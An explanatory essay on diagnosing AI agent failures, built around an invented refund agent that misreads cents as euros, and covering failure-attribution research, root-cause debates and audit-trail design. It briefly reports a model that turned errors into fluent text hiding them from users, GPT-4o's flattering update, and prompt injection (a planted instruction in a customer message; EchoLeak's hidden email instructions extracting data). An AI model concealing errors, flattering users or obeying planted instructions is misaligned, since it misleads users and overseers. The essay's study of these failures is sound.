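# Tracing the Actions of AI Agents to Diagnose and Correct Their Errors

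## What an AI agent does and what it leaves on record

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a code runner. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. A chatbot's user can check each answer as it arrives, but an agent that repairs software or settles a customer's complaint may take dozens or hundreds of actions before a person looks at the outcome. If the outcome is wrong, somebody has to work back through those actions to find the error and decide what to change. They work mainly from the transcript, the ordered record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one run.

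*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world to reach long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. A language model alone does not count as an agent under this definition. It comes closer when developers add scaffolding, which is the prompts, memory, tools and planning routines that structure calls to the model. The scaffold, which engineers often call a "harness", is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

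### The loop

The model only produces text. When an agent "calls a tool", the model writes a request in an agreed format and the scaffold carries it out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in detail for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's machine.

The scaffold first assembles the context, which is everything the model can read when producing its next output. In Codex, the context is a list containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, last, the user's request. The scaffold sends this list to the model, which writes some reasoning and then either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs any tool call, appends the request and its output to the list,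 and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model writes a final message. A step is one pass in which the model reads its context and produces a message or a tool call. The research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) follows the same cycle, with a cap on the number of steps.

Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, because its engineers chose not to rely on the server to store it. Each new request therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous context. If a tool returns a number at step 1, the model receives that number again at steps 2, 3 and 4, along with anything the agent has since written based on it.

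That holds until the context grows too long. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length of the context after each tool result, and the harness compacts the context once it passes a threshold. Codex also does this, replacing the list with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. The model then works from the condensed version, which may no longer include the original tool result.

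### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented example, an online shop owes a customer €48.00 for a lamp that arrived broken, and a refund agent handles the complaint. The shop's order tool gives prices in cents, but its payout tool takes amounts in euros.

1. The agent reads the customer's message and calls the order tool. The tool returns one lamp, delivered, amount "4800", currency "EUR". Nothing in the result states that the unit is cents.
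2. The agent calls the policy tool, which returns the rule that the shop refunds broken goods in full.
3. The agent writes in its reasoning that the customer is due €4,800 and saves that figure in a case note. The note tool returns "saved".
4. The agent calls the payout tool with the amount "4800.00" in euros. The tool returns "succeeded".
5. The agent looks up the payment to check it. The result is €4,800.00, which matches the case note.
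6. The agent emails the customer that the refund is on its way.
7. The agent closes the case with the message that it has paid the refund in full.

The shop has paid €4,752 too much, but no tool returned an error, and every tool result in the list is true. The order amount is 4,800 cents, the payout succeeded, and the payment matches the note.

Real payment services differ in this way. According to Stripe's documentation page *Supported currencies*, amounts are given in a currency's minor unit, so 1000 means 10 US dollars. Stripe treats the yen as having no minor unit, so 10 means ¥10. PayPal's sample request for a one-dollar refund gives the value as "1.00". The invented shop's payout tool lacks a check that Stripe has. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, the system raises an error when someone tries to refund more than remains on the original charge. With that check, the refund run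 would have stopped at step 4 with an error message.

Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble with units even without tools. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly worked solutions to school maths problems and let them finish. In some solutions the unit changed midway, for example from minutes to seconds, while the arithmetic stayed valid. Accuracy fell by more than 5% even for mid-sized models. Larger models handled arithmetic mistakes in the worked part much better than smaller ones did, but models of every size had difficulty with unit changes. This evidence is indirect for refund agents, because the unit changed in the reasoning, not in a tool result.

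### Why the error surfaces late

At step 5 the agent checked the payment against its own note, but the note already contained the wrong figure, so the check could only pass. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the general pattern. A conventional program throws an exception where it fails, but an agent's wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have been based on it.

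Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often this happens. They studied 2,518 runs from software repair, work in a computer terminal and bioinformatics, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point and led away from any path that could still solve the task. (By that standard one could argue about step 3 of the refund run. The order result gave no unit, though €4,800 is an odd price for a lamp.)

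In the software runs, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may come from hard tasks, where any step is more likely to be wrong, so the ratio probably overstates how much one error causes the next. This problem doesn't affect the finding that 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains ended on a step that looked correct on its own. With no visible sign of an error, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

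Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error trace exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. The refund agent is in a worse position than either, because nothing in its environment compares a payout with a price. Its run is easier to trace than many, though, because it has a single turning point. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had none, and the failure built up gradually.

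Failures were also often silent in *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems made up of several agents, where 75.17% of them produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error signal. Sometimes the tool is at fault and returns a wrong response with no trace of an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measures such faults in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. In the refund case, by contrast, the order tool's figure was right and the agent misread it.

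Even when a component emits an error, the message may not reach anyone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes one personal-assistant system that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. In one class of its failures, the model turned errors into fluent, plausible text for the user. One system is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the case shows that the model itself can hide an error.

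### Record and explanation

Huo and colleagues list four kinds of information in each recorded step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. For the refund run, such a record shows that "4800" arrived at step 1 and that the agent first wrote €4,800 at step 3. It doesn't show why the model took the number for euros. Possible causes include the missing unit label, the agent's instructions and the model's training. Chan and colleagues draw this distinction with the terms "visibility", for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and "explainability", for whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output.

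Reliability engineers also distinguish between recording what a system did and diagnosing why it went wrong. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large computer systems, describes logs as useful because they let an engineer see exactly what a process was doing at a given moment. To diagnose a problem, the engineer must also form hypotheses about the cause and try to refute them, either by comparing them with the observed state of the system or by making a controlled change and watching the result.

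The agent's reasoning is part of the record, although it reads like an explanation. If the transcript contains the sentence "the customer is due €4,800", then the model wrote it, but whether it reflects the computation that led to the payout is an empirical question. The operator may not have the full text of the reasoning. According to Bolin, the Codex scaffold receives it as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt.

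The gap between record and explanation is narrower with ordinary software. If a conventional program had paid the refund, an engineer could open its code and find the line that passes the order amount to the payout function without dividing by 100. That line would explain the error for every order in euros. The refund agent's scaffold is also ordinary code, so an engineer can inspect it the same way. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them can be read as a rule about cents.

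A model's output also varies between runs. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws one of them at random, so an identical context can lead to "48.00" in one run and "4800.00" in another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) splits consistency into three aspects: whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, whether they take similar paths to it, and how much the computing and money they use varies. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding-agent configuration ran five times on each of 32 test cases. It always passed 15, always failed one and had mixed results on 16. The experimenters chose a mid-range model because it was unreliable enough to expose such variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of 24 tasks with at least one pass in five runs, only 12 passed every time. Across models,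 the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18.0% to 46.0% on the same 50 tasks.

Huo and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast between agents and traditional software when they say that traditional software gives the same output for the same input. Google's chapter warns that race conditions, faults that depend on the exact timing of events, can be very hard to reproduce. But in an agent, the component that makes the decisions is itself random, so running the case again, the most natural test of a repair, is less reliable. If the refund agent misreads the amount in one run out of five, five reruns with no repair will all come out right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

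### Detection, containment, diagnosis and correction

Eleven days after the payout, a bookkeeper comparing refunds with sales notices the €4,800. This is detection, which establishes that something is wrong and perhaps how much it cost. The next step is containment, in which the shop suspends the agent's access to the payout tool so that no other customer receives a hundred times too much. The shop then has to find out why the agent paid €4,800, which is diagnosis, and change whatever was responsible so that the error does not recur, which is correction of the cause.

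Getting the €4,752 back is what quality managers call a "correction". *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, from the American standards institute ANSI, explains that under the international standard ISO 9000:2015 a correction eliminates a detected fault, while a "corrective action" eliminates the fault's cause. The shop can therefore reclaim its money without knowing that cents had anything to do with the error. ANSI adds that organisations often make a correction without considering the cause.

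A team can contain the damage from an error before diagnosing its cause. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should stop the damage before looking for the root cause, while preserving evidence such as logs. In the refund case, that means saving the transcript before anyone resets the agent. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency's guidance for security incidents, likewise lists limiting damage, finding root causes and restoring operations as separate tasks for incident handlers.

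Success at one of these activities is weak evidence of success at another. In the experiments on silent API failures, agents that received a warning about a suspect result still answered wrongly 70.1% of the time, although their stated confidence fell. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this rate to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0 to 59% across models. So the agents had noticed the warning, but most still gave a number until the prompt allowed them to abstain.

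*AIR* (2026), an incident-response framework for LLM agents, reports detection rates above 90% and success rates above 95% for remediation and eradication. It has stages for detection, containment, recovery and eradication, but none for diagnosis. Developers or an LLM write rules in advance that specify what triggers a response and how to remedy the problem, so much of the thinking about causes has to happen before the incident. Conversely, the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that one diagnostic method's published scores measure only diagnosis, because its developers left automated repair to future work. Such a method would get full credit for naming step 3 of the refund run, whether or not the error is fixed for the next customer.

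## The argument that an error must be understood before it can be fixed

An attribution method can identify step 3 as the point where the refund run went wrong, but the shop still has to decide what to change. The usual argument for diagnosis is that different faults can produce the same mistake and each needs its own fix, so fixing the wrong fault leaves the actual one in place for the next customer. If this is right, an error must be understood before it can be fixed. Researchers have defined the point of failure precisely, but its cause is harder to define.

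### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that later work treats as standard. Call a run τ, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run and a step t at which the agent made a mistake. Keep everything before t, replace the action at t with a correct one, and adjust the later steps to fit. If the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds, the mistake at t is a decisive error. Several steps can pass this test, so Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

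t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

In the refund run, a correction at either step 3 or step 4 would give the customer the right sum. If the agent writes €48.00 at step 3, the later steps use that figure. If it makes the mistake at step 3 but enters "48.00" at step 4, the refund is still correct. A correction at step 5 would be too late because the money has already been sent. Step 3 is the earlier of the two, so t* = 3.

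Choosing the earliest step is a convention, as *HPFA* (2026) acknowledges. *DeFA* (2026) instead compares how directly each qualifying step explains the failure, which could favour the payout at step 4. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not seek a single answer, arguing that a task often has several valid solutions and a failed run can therefore have several valid attributions. Human experts also find the choice hard. The three who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues were unsure about roughly 15% to 30% of their labels.

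Correcting a step also requires knowing the correct action. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at every step. Anyone who knows the price of the lamp can supply it for a refund, but perhaps nobody can for an open research question. Versions of the definition also differ in what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps so that they are right, whereas in *ReCast* (2026) the system itself continues from the corrected step and may go wrong again.

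The definition's main limitation for repair is that only the agent's own actions can be decisive errors. If the order tool had returned "4800 cents" at step 1, the run would probably have succeeded. But a tool result is not the agent's action, so the definition can never identify the missing word "cents" as the decisive error.

### Agents that act by chance

The definition assumes that correcting a step settles the outcome. A real agent may succeed on one continuation and fail on the next, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. One way to write the effect of step t is:

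Dₜ = P(failure | steps 1 to t as recorded) − P(failure | steps 1 to t−1 as recorded, step t drawn afresh)

Suppose the refund agent misreads the amount in one run out of five and always pays the figure in its note. The probability of failure is 20% before step 3 and 100% after the wrong note, so D₃ = 0.8. Looking up the order and the policy leaves the probability at 20%, so D₁ and D₂ are zero. Failure is already certain at step 4, so D₄ is also zero. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, has a similar quantity called the "advantage". Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that it measures how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the advantage of the mistake at step 3 is −0.8.

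Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates a related effect by experiment. The software holds a run fixed up to some step, has the model draw that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome that actually occurred. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 3, however, so the harmless order lookup would seem to have an effect of 0.8. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still makes a measurable difference, which is again step 3. Redrawing step 4 would not help, because the agent would read its own wrong note and enter 4800.00 again, although an oracle could rescue the run there. Shah checked the method on small artificial processes with planted causes, which are much easier than real runs.

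### Four causes of the refund error

Even if every method points to step 3, at least four different faults could have led the agent to write €4,800 there. The order result gave no unit, but the tool's documentation may have, and the scaffold normally includes that documentation in the context.

| Cause | Fix | Record that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's documentation never gave the unit | State the unit in the documentation | The documentation as it stood that day |
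| The scaffold cut off the part that gave the unit | Change the rule for shortening text | The full documentation next to the exact context at step 3 |
| The model had the unit in its context and ignored it | Convert the amount in code, or change the model or its instructions | The exact context with the unit in it, plus reruns showing how often the model ignores it |
| Someone planted a false instruction in the customer's message, stating that order amounts are in euros | Stop customers' text from setting payment rules | The message as the model received it, with its origin |

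A log that lists only tool calls and results could look identical in all four cases, but the cases need different fixes. Training the model to read documentation more carefully won't help if the unit never reached the model, and neither will better documentation if the scaffold cuts it off.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) places the fault at a step that received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output, or upstream if something earlier accounts for the error. By this rule, step 3 is at fault only if the model ignored a unit it had been given. Applying the rule requires the exact input to the step, which the log of tool calls doesn't contain.

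### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups, drawing on methods that aviation and other industries use to investigate accidents.

- **System factors** come from development and stay the same across uses. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffold.
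- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues mean observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

The undocumented unit is a contextual factor, and the shortened documentation is a system factor. The planted instruction is contextual, but a system factor also contributes if the scaffold doesn't screen incoming text. Ignoring a unit that was in the context is a cognitive error. It is a failure of observation if the model missed the line stating the unit, or of understanding if it processed the line but didn't connect it to "4800".

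But the agent mistakes cents for euros in all four cases, so each contains a cognitive error. In the framework, cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors and come immediately before the harm. "The model misunderstood the amount" is therefore true in every case, but the shop can't learn from it what to change. Identifying the system and contextual factors helps more, because it shows who could act, such as the owner of the order tool or the engineers who maintain the scaffold.

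Ezell and colleagues present the framework as a way to generate hypotheses and apply it to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Public information suggested factors in all three groups, but did not show whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but outsiders would need logs, reasoning traces and system documentation to judge whether the fix was adequate.

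### Fixes that need no diagnosis

People often fix things without knowing what was wrong, and the simplest way is to try again. If each refund run fails independently with probability 20%, two runs both fail 4% of the time, and five runs all fail about 0.03% of the time. But if the documentation never gave the unit and the agent always reads 4800 as euros, every retry will repeat the error.

Real agents make both kinds of error, and repeated runs show how much of each. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, ran four current models eight times on each of 50 simulated banking tasks. If every task had the same odds and every attempt were independent, retries would leave very few tasks unsolved. In fact they leave many:

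| Agent | Success in one try | Tries | Unsolved if odds were equal | Actually unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 5 | 0.65% | 23.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 5 | 12.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single-turn banking | 42.0% | 8 | 1.3% | 32% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, single-turn banking | 55.0% | 8 | 0.2% | 20% |

The gap between the last two columns comes from tasks that an agent fails nearly every time. Some of these may be too hard for the model, so the gap doesn't prove that each has a removable cause. But Rupawalla's closer look suggests specific errors. In one task, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check on how much money was available to pay suppliers. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much of the loan the borrower had already drawn but left it out of the calculation. In 27 of 32 attempts at another task, the agents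 credited a customer with sums that already had fees deducted and then charged the fees again.

Switching to another model can also sometimes fix an error without a diagnosis. When asked to divide $40,000 among three partners, Gemini 4 Argon got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven, while Opus and Sol were right every time. Switching would not have helped with the supplier payments, which every model got wrong.

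Retrying can also do harm. According to *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), a failed attempt that stays in the context raises the error rate of the next one, so clearing the context first reduces the number of attempts needed. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry pays the customer twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) greatly reduced such duplicates in a simulation without changing the model. Their software checks whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it, and attaches a key that lets the server recognise a repeated request. This works without a diagnosis of each incident, but it relies on the general diagnosis that a tool's reply can differ from what the tool actually did.

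A shop could also hold every refund above €500 until a person approves it, which would have stopped the €4,800 payment whatever its cause. For a larger example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* recounts that in one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, coupling trains killed about 16,000 railroad workers and disabled 170,000. Managers blamed worker error. The death rate fell once the government outlawed coupling by hand, without anyone having to explain each worker's mistake.

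A block can miss some errors, however. An item that costs €3.00 appears as "300", and a mistaken refund of €300 passes under the €500 limit. The shop could instead block any refund larger than the order amount, but a programmer who doesn't know that the order amount is in cents will compare "4800.00" with "4800" and let the payment through. A tighter block therefore seems to require more knowledge of the cause. Even a block that stops the wrong refund doesn't get the customer the correct €48.

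Rolling back an update requires less understanding of the error. If the errors began with the update, restoring the previous version removes them, whichever change was responsible. This is useful when changes interact. Ezell and colleagues recall that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. But a rollback also discards the update's improvements, and it doesn't fix faults that the previous version already had.

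Developers can also retrain the model on outcomes, rewarding runs in which the customer gets the right sum. Much of current agents' ability comes from such training. But it is poorly suited to fixing one particular error because, as Oh and colleagues point out, a single score for a run of hundreds of actions gives little information about which action was responsible for the result. If the unit is undocumented, the model may learn from experience that this tool uses cents. It would then pay customers correctly until the tool's owner switched to euros, after which it would pay them a hundredth of what they were due.

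Each of these fixes can work on an error that nobody has explained, so "precondition" is too strong a word. But without a diagnosis, the shop can't tell in advance which future errors a fix will cover, and has to find out by testing.

### London's argument from medicine

Testing may be enough, even without an explanation. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI systems be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its workings remain uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. London called a blanket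 preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", and concluded that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing of results matters more than explaining them.

By this reasoning, a shop that can't tell why its model ignores units could reword the instructions and run the agent on 300 test orders. An agent with a 1% error rate would complete all 300 without a mistake only about 5% of the time. A run with no mistakes would therefore be good evidence that the error rate on such orders is below 1%, even if the cause of the original error were still unknown.

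Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that the health benefit of accurate output depends on how doctors and patients respond to it. Doctors may reject or misuse a system they can't interpret, so a less accurate but more interpretable system could do more good. This is a fair point about systems that advise people, but it is weaker for an agent that pays refunds on its own. It applies again if the shop has a person approve large payments.

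A more serious problem for the shop is that a test shows only how the agent behaves under the conditions tested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* distinguishes consistency across repeated runs from robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour when conditions change. Testing the agent on three hundred ordinary orders would provide little evidence of robustness. If a planted instruction caused the error, an agent still vulnerable to such instructions could pass the whole test. The shop therefore needs some idea of what went wrong to choose the right test cases. London's own position is compatible with this, since it would restrict a system to the specific tasks on which people have validated it.

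London also contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to explain a design and improve it. Much of the refund system is closer to engineering, because people can read the tool's documentation, the rule that shortens it and the customer's message. Only the model's failure to use a line in its context resembles the case of lithium, and London's argument is strongest there.

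### Root causes and hindsight

Some safety researchers object to the idea that an accident has a single cause. The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that well-defended systems suffer accidents only when several small faults combine. Each fault is necessary but none is sufficient, so he considers it wrong to call any one of them the "root cause". In his view, the label reflects a social need to blame something specific. Knowing the outcome also distorts the investigation, because warning signs look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time.

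The refund run fits this description. The loss required an amount without a unit, a model that didn't flag €4,800 as too much for a lamp, a payout tool with no upper limit, and a check that compared the payment with the agent's own note. The tool's owner and the model's developer might each name the other's component as the root cause.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, describes a similar choice in *Engineering a Safer World*. In 1995 the pilot of an airliner approaching Cali in Colombia typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon named Rozo. The approach chart used that letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for that entry, from pilot error to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. She thinks an investigator's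 choice among them may reflect the investigator more than the accident.

In practice, people tend to blame the human operator. According to *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error* by Sidney Dekker, Cook and colleagues, people attribute over 70% of critical incidents in large complex systems to human error. *Complex Systems Failure*, another part of the book, argues that "human error" is a label people apply afterwards and never the cause. "Model error" can easily become the same kind of label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how, in a team of agents, one may introduce a planning mistake, another may act reasonably on the corrupted result, and a third may expose the defect when it runs a check. Blaming the last visible error then confuses the step that revealed the defect with the step that caused it.

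Leveson's account of the DC-10 shows how a convenient label for an error can leave the hazard in place. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way along with the control cables that ran through it. The pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. But the door could look closed when it wasn't, and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator did not order changes that removed the hazard until after this crash.

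The DC-10 case is evidence against the idea of a single root cause, but it also supports diagnosis. Investigators had recommended design changes after Windsor, but the manufacturer acted on a different factor. If every fault was necessary, as Cook holds, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident. The shop therefore needs to know at least one contributing factor that it can change and that would also matter in future cases, but it doesn't need a complete explanation or a unique cause.

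The formal definitions can accommodate this. *FALAT* (2026) replaces the decisive step with the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would make the run succeed. Shah divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each step contributes across all combinations of steps. In an artificial process that failed only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about zero. Methods that look for a single cause have difficulty with converging faults. In *AgentEval* (2026), 41% of the wrong attributions came from cases where independent earlier failures met at a single step.

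Removing one factor may still not be enough. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, the government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. Leveson points out that managers had also switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, and that the equipment for neutralising and burning off escaping gas was inadequate. With those faults in place, something else would eventually have set off an accident even if the pipe had been cleaned properly.

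Cook goes further and argues that fixes at the end of the chain achieve little, because the mix of faults keeps changing and an identical accident is already extremely unlikely. That seems doubtful for AI agents. A shop may run the same model in the same scaffold on thousands of orders, and Rupawalla's agents repeated the same mistakes across attempts and even across models. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports 142 failures in a run of 500 tasks, and 115 of them closely resembled at least one later failure, even though the system had added lessons in between. Some of them probably resembled each other because the tasks were similar. Still, if the missing unit misled the refund agent, it will probably make the same mistake on the next refund, and adding the word "cents" would prevent that even if every other weakness remained.

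## What an audit trail for an agent contains

Adding the word "cents" helps only if the agent made its mistake because the word was missing, and the shop can't tell that from a log of tool calls and results alone. An audit trail is a set of logs that the operator keeps complete, in order and safe from alteration, so that someone else can later reconstruct what happened.

Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for such logs in 2024, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. With an identifier, the other party in an interaction would know that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring would let a company analyse an agent's activity as it happens. Chan and colleagues called for more study of all three measures before anyone adopted them. They also noted that the company that runs an agent can usually see everything the agent produces, while a tool's provider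 sees only the requests to that tool. The payout service's provider could log a request for €4,800.00, but it couldn't see that the lamp cost €48.

### One entry from the refund run

The table shows what a useful entry for step 4, the payout, could contain. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run R-2291, step 4, follows step 3 | Where in the run did this happen? |
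| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:14:07 UTC | When did the agent act? |
| Agent and model | Refund agent 2.3, exact model version, randomness setting 0.7 | Which system made the decision, and does the shop still use it? |
| Instructions and scaffold | Instructions version 14, scaffold build 508 | Had anyone changed them shortly before? |
| Context | Full text, with the source of each part | What could the model read, and who wrote it? |
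| Tool documentation | Order tool version 7, payout tool version 3 | What had the tools' owners written about units? |
| Model output | Available reasoning and the request for a payout | What did the model write before the money moved? |
| Tool call | Payout, "4800.00", EUR, order 5513 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Tool result | "succeeded", payment P-80417 | What did the tool report back? |
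| Authority | Acts for customer service, may create refunds, no upper limit | Did the agent have permission, and from whom? |
| Approval | None, and no rule required one | Did a person see the payment first? |
| Outside effect | Payment provider's record: €4,800.00 sent at 10:14:09 | What changed outside the shop's own system? |

With the context and the tool documentation, the shop can distinguish the four possible causes of the refund error. The agent made its mistake at step 3, but the entry for step 4 is enough here because each new context begins with a copy of the previous one. Once the scaffold condenses the context, later entries no longer contain a full copy of earlier ones, so the trail has to preserve what the model read at every step, or enough to rebuild it.

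The authority and approval fields are harder to fill in when agents pass work to each other. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without records that connect the request to the booking, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

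Kühlewind and Birkholz's document is a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards. It proposes four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- **Action records** describe what an agent did, at the point where the action took effect.
- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
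- **Authorization transition records** show how permissions changed during the run.

All the records from one run share a trace identifier, and each points to the event before it. In one of the draft's examples, a user's approval widens an agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. An auditor reading such records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In the refund case, the auditor would find that the agent had permission to pay €4,800, because nobody had set a limit.

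Under the draft, outside services also keep their own records of the requests they receive, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The outside effect in the table therefore comes from the payment provider. The agent's log and the provider's record both show that €4,800 left the account, which confirms the amount paid but not that it was correct. Someone has to compare the payment with the order to find the error.

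### What belongs in an incident report

Much of this information is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues sort the information into three kinds and specify, for each, what should go in the incident report and what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Kind of information | In the report by default | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing about users | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every scaffold component, with times and anonymised identifiers |
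| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, exact versions, harmless settings such as the random seed | Details of training and design, change logs and, in serious cases, secure access to the scaffold's code or the model |
| Tool information | The tool's identity, version, abilities, instructions and access requirements | The agent's requests, the tool's replies, its errors, and its state before, during and after use |

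They suggest linking to an archived copy of a tool's documentation from the time of the incident, if that documentation is public. Outsiders could then check whether the order tool's documentation lacked the unit. The other three explanations for the refund error depend on what the model read, including a customer's private message, so to test those, outsiders would usually need the material reserved for investigators.

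Ezell and colleagues also match each item to the causes it can help identify. System prompts and change logs can help identify system factors, while users' prompts and tool errors can help identify contextual factors. They consider the model's reasoning and actions useful for identifying all of the causes in their framework, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output. Exact versions and settings are also useful if investigators want to run the case again.

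Even a complete activity log can miss something. If an agent works in a web browser, its log may consist of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### Traces and spans

Software engineers already have a standard way to record a process with many parts: a trace, which is the collection of spans for one job. Each span records one operation, with its start time, end time and named fields. If one operation starts another, the second operation's span is nested inside the first's.

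OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for these records so that different monitoring tools can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* call the span for a whole agent run `invoke_agent`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* call a tool call `execute_tool` and an exchange with a chat model `chat`. Under these conventions, the first four steps of the refund run could look like this:

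```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├─ chat                        (step 1)
├─ execute_tool get_order
├─ chat                        (step 2)
├─ execute_tool get_policy
├─ chat                        (step 3)
├─ execute_tool save_note
├─ chat                        (step 4)
└─ execute_tool send_payout
```

With the default settings, this trace wouldn't contain the amount of the payout. A tool span should include the tool's name and, where available, its description and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are recorded only if the operator turns this on. The same is true of the agent's instructions, the messages it received and the full definitions of its tools, which list the inputs each tool accepts. The field for the type of error would be empty because the payout succeeded. The shop would learn that its agent had called the payout tool and how long the call took.

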